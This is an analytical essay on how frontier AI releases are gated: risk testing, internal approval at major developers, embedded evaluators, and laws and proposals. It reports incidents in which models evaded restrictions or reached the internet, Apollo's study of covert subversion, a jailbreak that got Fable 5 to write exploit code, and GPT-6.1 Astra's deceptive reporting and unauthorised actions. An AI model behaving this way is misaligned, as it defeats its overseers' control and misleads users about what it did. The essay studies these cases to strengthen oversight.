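With confidence bounds, a test can have three results. The model passes if the upper bound on risk is below the ceiling and fails if the lower bound is above the ceiling. If the ceiling lies between the two bounds, the test is inconclusive. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a study of a small model whose outputs had to pass an external check before release, used both bounds and a three-outcome rule. The researchers revised the rule after an independent review, before collecting any data.

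Small tests of dangerous abilities can easily be inconclusive. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its success rate of about 3% to 56%. If a company had set a threshold of 25%, it could not have told from this test whether the model was above or below it.

Gekker and colleagues point out that missing a dangerous ability can lead to serious harm, while an overly strict test restricts useful models and may lose credibility by the time a real danger appears. The usual 95% confidence level doesn't account for these consequences. Kaur shows how a regulator could include them. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is considered equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, release is justified only once the evidence has moved the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of safety.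 Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% to that standard takes 915 prompts with no harmful response. However, the number of prompts needed depends on the starting odds, and a company eager to release could choose favourable ones.

Developers have sometimes treated an inconclusive result as if the model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic has done this for known chemical and biological weapons since Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. A year later, OpenAI paused Astra's training as a similar precaution.

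This precaution is sensible when the safeguards already exist, because applying them to a model that doesn't need them mostly means some unnecessary refusals and extra cost. But it can also weaken the incentive to find out whether the model needs them. Anthropic was still unsure about Opus 4.7, although better tests might not have settled the question. When the required safeguards aren't ready, a company has more reason to resist a precautionary rating, because the rating would stop the release.

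A precautionary rating also doesn't show whether the model's risk is below the ceiling. If the test of the added safeguards is inconclusive too, the upper bound on risk is above the ceiling and the model does not pass. The Forum describes one option for such cases. Developers add safeguards meant to cover the whole range of possible results, then keep testing while a limited group uses the model. This can produce better evidence about problems that build up gradually, but it is poorly suited to harms that could happen suddenly on the first day.

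## How a release decision is made inside a company

At the largest developers, safety specialists usually assess the test results, conclusive or not, and senior executives decide what to do about them. OpenAI has described its procedure in some detail, and its first review comes well before any customer uses the model.

### From training to use by staff

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Each review covers the model and its safeguards together, because safeguards that are adequate for a model in a sealed environment may be inadequate for one that can change the company's code.

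During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know how well the model behaves, so it relies mainly on containment. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents that should be isolated from them. OpenAI also measures monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its plan to cheat.

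Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes who can stop work at this stage. Classifiers check the model's activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what often happens before a product launch.

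Since the alert can take 30 minutes, a model could be active for an hour before anyone has to stop it. Once instructed, operators can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, and work halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. IT之家 adds that the stop control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. After a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

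A model in internal deployment may have access to the wider internet, the company's code and staff messages on Slack. OpenAI then relies more on real-time monitoring and on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend.

In July 2026, OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built to work alone for long periods. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. It once posted to public pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions allowed it to use only Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed a limited deployment. Its earlier tests had evidently missed the problem, and the company promised to test models over longer tasks.

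People outside the company can also be harmed at this stage. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground. A less visible danger is that internal models write much of the code used to develop their successors, so a faulty or deceptive model could distort the experiments researchers rely on. Anthropic has begun to treat internal use as a separate decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company limited staff use of a frontier model while it strengthened its controls. It will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train later ones.

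One drawback of delaying internal use is that the developer learns later whether the model meets the capability floor, the gate's other threshold.

### Safety cases

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026, but by November it listed them among the processes it had introduced. Because only two months passed between the two statements, OpenAI's safety cases probably still fall short of the standard in aviation or nuclear power.

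To build a safety case, the developer breaks its overall claim of safety into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups now working inside OpenAI, is assessing four claims of this kind about whether models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces them:

- Training did not reward subversion.
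- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if attempts would go unnoticed. Even if reviewers were 95% sure of each claim, they would be only 81% sure that all four were true (0.95⁴), assuming the claims were independent.

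The safety argument has to change with the kind of release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists three claims a developer might make about misuse: the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, monitoring catches abusers before they do unacceptable harm, or the people with access can be trusted. A developer can justify a restricted release largely by the third claim, but not a general release, which therefore needs much better evidence for the first two.

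The main benefit of a safety case is that a sceptical reviewer can attack a specific claim instead of a general impression that the model is fine. Its main weakness is that the company seeking approval usually writes it and chooses the evidence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this by requiring the company to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. A reviewer can later check whether any of those conditions has arisen.

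### Who approves a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's detailed rules for external release come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which the company is rewriting. Staff first run automated tests with indicative thresholds fixed in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

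If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works against it and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest changes. Under the framework, the group should keep its further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

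OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the SAG's advice. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". That is useful if the company has to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, but the wording applies equally to a release. The November post is even looser about the SAG's role in the three-stage process, saying only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG.

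The board is the main check on the executives. MediaNama reported that the first version of the framework, in 2023, let the board veto their decisions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board now oversees those decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI said that this committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee. It is therefore more independent of the product than the executives are. But it can delay a release only if it learns about a problem before the launch, and it depends largely on the company for that information.

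Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. Staff could therefore learn that leadership had overruled the SAG, even if the public never did.

### Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first rate the risk the model would pose without safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, the research or product teams, joined by reviewers from other fields if needed, review an assessment of the residual risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

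The "or" suggests that the Director could approve a release alone, but another passage makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval. The passages are consistent if the Director can block a release alone but needs the Chief AI Officer's agreement to approve one. Even then, the Director's power to refuse is weak, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, is responsible for providing the Director's staff, money and computing capacity, and also leads the work of building Meta's models. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but their reports ultimately go to the Director and the Chief AI Officer, as well as to an internal governance team.

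If a new model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than those Meta has already deployed, Meta can let a limited percentage of users try it in live tests after a preliminary assessment but before the full review is complete. If that assessment finds materially higher risk, Meta must add safeguards before the tests begin.

In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan was responsible for the safety policy but also helped run the business. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the roles may have changed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the delay of 30 November himself and said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January.

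Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model that has reached a capability threshold can be released externally only after an internal governance body approves its safety case. On paper, this body has more power than the SAG because it can refuse a release. But members of management lead such bodies. In April 2025, the company described a safety council led by co-founder Shane Legg and another co-chaired by its chief operating officer.

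| Developer | Power of safety staff | Who decides | Does the decider also answer for the product? | Who could overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advice only | Company leadership | Yes | The board's safety committee can delay a release |
| Meta | The Director can require tests and safeguards | Chief AI Officer | Yes | The chief executive; the board has oversight |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | The Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | The board |
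| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | An internal body must approve the safety case | That body | Partly, since senior managers lead the councils | Unclear |

A company could reasonably make one executive responsible for both limits. Someone has to weigh the benefits of a delay against its drawbacks, and an executive who controls the budget can order the extra work that would make a model safe. A safety officer with a veto and no stake in the product might block releases too often, because people would blame the officer for a disaster but never for withholding a useful model.

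Recent decisions give this argument some support. OpenAI's executives accepted an 11-day halt and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's executives postponed a launch. But companies have more reason to publicise launches they stop than launches they approve over an objection. It became known that OpenAI had approved the flattering GPT-4o update over an objection only because the update failed in public. A better arrangement would let the head of safety block a release and let the chief executive overrule the block only in writing, with a copy to the board. The chief executive would still make the final decision, but the objection would carry more weight than other advice.

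### Embedded evaluators

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have been able to watch some of this process from inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give independent teams lasting access like an employee's. These teams would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and training methods.

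Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that compared companies' safety policies, goes furthest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of architectural details because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic still aims to share them when the need is strong enough.

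Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need permission to publish. In October that tier included SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. By 30 November, Johnson was describing METR, SecureBio and Accenture as having "employee-like access", so either SecureBio's terms had improved or the phrase was being used more loosely.

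Anthropic chooses its evaluators, which limits their independence even when they have good access. The company says they should hold no shares in it and not depend on it financially. That condition will be hard to apply to Accenture, which also earns money by helping clients adopt AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work.

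OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo is looking for covert misbehaviour, METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

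Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment, but these terms are much narrower. The assessors have no access to Slack, where an outsider would be most likely to find disagreement over whether a model was ready. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report republished by HeadTopics, if Apollo is contacted by an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

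The publication rules have a similar weakness. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a test before a launch. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that such rules make it easy to hide problems. They may have a grievance, but they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and know how these collaborations work.

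thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Without that check, the assessors could find faults in a model's training but miss a decision by leadership to ignore the SAG. Transluce may get closer to the release decision in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to examine how evaluation results affect releases. At Anthropic, embedded evaluators are already meant to follow decisions about deployment as the company makes them.

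Neither company has said that its evaluators can block a release. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only tell Anthropic, and then the public, that something is wrong. Its influence therefore depends on timing. A critical report published before a launch may persuade the company to wait, but one published a month later can affect only the next launch. METR has asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

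Giving embedded evaluators a veto would make them more powerful but could make their reports less reliable. If they approved a release and the model later caused harm, they would have a reason to defend their decision. They are freer to criticise in their present role, but somebody else must have the power to act on what they find.

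## Who outside the company can enforce the gate

The European Union has the clearest legal power to keep a frontier model off its market. American states can fine a developer that ignores its own published safety rules, but they can't block a release. The federal government has no law written for this purpose, although it used export controls to force a model offline in June 2026.

| Instrument | What it does about risk | Can it stop a release? |
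|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, with no fixed ceiling | Yes, within the EU |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Makes each signatory set a ceiling and keep to it | Only through the Act |
| California SB 53 | Makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Deal with outside verifiers and auditors | No, as drafted |
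| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires disclosure | Apparently not |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Asks companies for internal controls and outside audits | No |
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | Required a licence before foreign nationals could use two models | Yes, in effect |

### European and state laws

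The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations to have. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to launch. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but if the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

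The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, under which each signatory writes its own criteria for accepting risk. The criteria must include a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that work less well than expected. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria, so the company chooses r_max but must apply it when deciding whether to launch. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

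This arrangement will be strict only if the Commission challenges companies whose criteria are lax. It has had its powers for four months, so it is too early to tell whether it will. Those powers also apply only in the EU, so a developer could avoid them by launching only outside it.

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so the state attorney general can enforce a ceiling that a company set for itself. But a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue brings in that much in about 26 minutes, compared with 11 days for the EU's maximum fine.

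A company can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so on a literal reading a company could loosen its ceiling, release a model and explain afterwards. Another way around the law is to write a separate framework for it. thezvi points out that Anthropic filed a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The state would probably find it much harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

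California's two 2026 laws are about who checks the developers. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state. Neither draft set a ceiling. A good auditor could still make SB 53 more effective by finding breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed, so that the attorney general can punish them.

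New York came closest to an outright ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban seems not to have survived the changes that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature before signing the act in December 2025. The amended act closely follows California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. It will require developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also lists RAISE as transparency legislation, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. He mentions them only in passing, but Anthropic supported all three and had reason to know what they contained.

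At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a much smaller group of users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June telling it to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including that of its own foreign employees.

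The Commerce Department's letter did not mention American users. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not verify customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government therefore caused the suspension, although Anthropic extended it to all users.

The trigger was a jailbreak by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards, used the model to find software flaws and had it write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic's marginal risk argument seems fairly good here, since an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could quickly have switched to GPT-5.5.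 Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare notes that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires, and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

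The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But "release" normally means handing over something like source code, and a Fable user sees the model's answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

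Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. The essay responds that the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, and the order had a stronger basis for covering foreign employees who could access the weights. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

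Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access began to return the next day. Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to deal with security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing it and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

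The June order had obvious defects as a risk ceiling. Nobody outside the government knew where the limit was, and the letter left American criminals free to use the model. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, and had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had already filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. This does not prove that the order was political, but outsiders could have checked if the criteria had been published.

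Its influence extended beyond Anthropic to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed mandatory licensing, but Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, describes the result as licensing in practice, with requirements that the administration didn't know. After seeing a competitor lose its best product in 90 minutes, a company is unlikely to treat a government request as optional.

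### Proposals for a power to block

Several proposals in Congress would put such a power into law. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. The act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. The word "imminent" sets a high threshold for intervention. Releasing the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen a year later might not meet it, although a block would be most useful at the time of release.

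The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power would mostly help after a release, and only with models the developer still controls.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing something closer to a gate. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a draft that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also debating a power to block unsafe models that would involve the federal courts, where a company could challenge the decision. Court involvement would address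 the main procedural complaint about the Fable 5 order but slow the process somewhat. It was still unclear what would count as "reasonable", and the measure would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for a bill. But Trump has rejected new rules. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, said he expected a veto (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

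Anthropic has made the most detailed proposal of any company. In his June essay, Dario Amodei proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A government agency or licensed private body would test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only on those grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and also meet a size threshold, which The Decoder reports can mean over $500 million in AI revenue.

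By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop internal training and deployment as well as commercial release. He set out five principles for legislation that would allow this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), one principle would let the authorities stop a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security. That would in effect make the companies' if-then commitments law. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors.

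Amodei wants legal compulsion because a single company that defects can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. Compulsion would also address the concern behind the clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic loosen their ceilings when rivals do, since a rival bound by the same law would be less able to undercut them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would keep federal law as a minimum that states could exceed, and would leave companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had complied with that law.

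### Approval on the model of drugs

Academics had been debating a stronger version for some years. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what they call approval regulation, in which a company must run required experiments and then obtain a government licence that depends on the results. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, so he isn't hostile to the idea in principle. But they find that it suits frontier AI badly in several ways.

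One difficulty with licensing models like drugs is defining the product. A drug is a fixed substance that a doctor prescribes for a stated condition, whereas a developer can give a model new instructions and tools every week. It also isn't obvious who should apply for the licence when one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third builds it into a product.

The other problems concern the harms. A clinical trial can count side effects among the people who took the drug, but AI can harm people who never used the model, and a study of its users would miss those harms. Nor can anyone yet list the possible harms of AI with confidence, or estimate their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would be a mistake, but that better tests and experience with other forms of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties.

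These points count more heavily against a licence than against a power to block. Under a licence, the developer must show that R is below r_max, so an inconclusive test keeps the model off the market. Under a power to block, the regulator must show that R is above r_max, so the developer can release the model after the same test. GPT-5.5's result on the simulated network attack, for example, was inconclusive against a limit of 25%. If that limit had been law, the developer could have released the model under a power to block but not under a licence.

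Amodei's proposals leave open whether a developer must prove a model safe before release or a regulator must prove it dangerous to block it. The FAA certifies a type of aircraft before it carries passengers, which is licensing, but he mostly writes about blocking models that present unacceptable risks. Because tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive, the burden of proof is the most important issue for a bill to settle. A reasonable compromise would make the developer prove safety only once a model has crossed a capability threshold, and leave the burden on the regulator for all other models.

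### Capture, incumbents and weak tests

Critics of both approaches worry about who would control the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's November plan "Skynet with a press office", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses the officials who would hold the off switch. He also expects large laboratories with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out everyone else. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley also opposes letting AI companies write their own regulations and would rather make them pay for the damage their agents do.

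Le Pogam is too hard on Amodei about the officials, since both essays call for protection against arbitrary decisions. But aviation regulation is itself vulnerable to capture. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded it. AI regulators would be under more pressure to delegate, because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them. *What Should Be Done* reported in June that the federal centre for testing AI had lost a new director within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos.

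How much the rule would favor incumbents depends on which companies it covers and what compliance costs. A size test like Anthropic's would exempt nearly all start-ups, presumably including most companies that make video tools. The burden would be heaviest for a challenger that had just grown large enough to be covered. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1% for one with $20 billion. This would make it harder to compete with incumbents, though compliance would probably cost little compared with training a frontier model.

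Liability doesn't require a licensing office, and it gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. It is weaker against the disasters that risk ceilings are meant to prevent, because a court can act only after the harm and the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Liability makes sense as an addition to a power to block releases, which is how Amodei treats it, but it is a poor substitute for that power.

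The hardest objection to answer is that risk measurement is weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He still supports giving the government the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. thezvi worries that a company could satisfy any written requirement for a risk report without doing serious work. Both are right, and the Fable 5 case suggests a partial remedy. If Commerce had been required to publish its evidence and a limit, Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same could have been tested directly.

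### Would a legal capability floor help?

None of these laws or proposals sets a capability floor for general-purpose models. The limits of 10²⁵ calculations only determine which models or developers the rules cover, so a weak model below the limit can go on sale freely. The closest requirement is in the EU's AI Act, under which "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The EU has postponed that requirement, and it applies to particular uses.

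A regulator that set a floor on benefits would get evidence about them. A government deciding whether to block a model now sees detailed tests of its dangers but little except marketing about its uses, so it can't easily judge what the public would lose. A floor could also keep out the occasional open-weight model that is more useful to criminals than to anyone else, and it would make it harder for developers to exaggerate their models' benefits.

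But the regulator would have to decide what the model must be good at. A drug has to work for the condition on its label, whereas a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Any floor based on average performance might block a model that is mediocre at programming but unusually good at Welsh, and Welsh speakers would lose a useful tool. Developers would also train for the official test, and regulators would find it hard to keep up.

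A floor would help incumbents more than a ceiling does. If the regulator raised the floor as the best models improved, a newcomer would have to nearly match the leaders before it could earn any revenue. The floor would also reward developers for making models more capable. More capable models tend to need better safeguards, so the floor could make the ceiling harder to meet.

Regulators can get most of the benefit in other ways. They could require developers to publish evidence that a model works for the uses they advertise, and fine them if the evidence is false. Regulators of medicine, banking or aviation could each set the minimum reliability a model must meet before it is used in their field. A medical regulator can decide how often software may misread a prescription, which is much easier than deciding how good a model must be at everything.

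## What happens to a model that is capable but not safe enough

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra by its own choice, not on a regulator's order. It confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

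Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks. It was also less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls laziness. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarises the Journal's account of two ways in which the model was worse. It was more deceptive, at times failing to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also overstepped its authority by continuing without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

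Unauthorized actions and incomplete reports make each other more serious. Someone who leaves an agent working for an hour depends on its report to learn what it did. If the agent deletes a folder it had no permission to touch and doesn't report it, the user may not find out until somebody needs the files.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction". Suppose an agent has to update a customer database and its login fails. The agent should try again if the server is busy, but if it lacks permission, it should stop and ask rather than use a colleague's password. Training that rewards finished work encourages the agent to get past both obstacles.

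Greater persistence can make an agent both more useful and more dangerous. Suppose that of 100 tasks that run into an obstacle, 80 involve a technical fault and 20 involve a limit on what the agent may do. An agent that can't tell these apart and pushes on half the time will get past 40 faults and break 10 limits. If further training makes it push on 90% of the time, it will get past 72 faults and break 18 limits. The trade-off would disappear if the agent learned to recognise limits.

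GPT-6 Astra had seemed to show that a model could improve in both capability and safety. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. But a lazy model can do well on this test, because if it gives up on an impossible task, it has no reason to go beyond its target. Some of GPT-6 Astra's perfect score may have come from the laziness that OpenAI reduced in its successor. This is a guess, although it fits Jain's account. OpenAI could check it by reporting how often each model completed the difficult but possible tasks.

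OpenAI also published a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It disclosed much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain has said publicly which way the results moved, but has not given the rates of deception or overreach, the number of trials or the pass mark. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model exceeded the ceiling narrowly, as "didn't quite" suggests, or by a wide margin.

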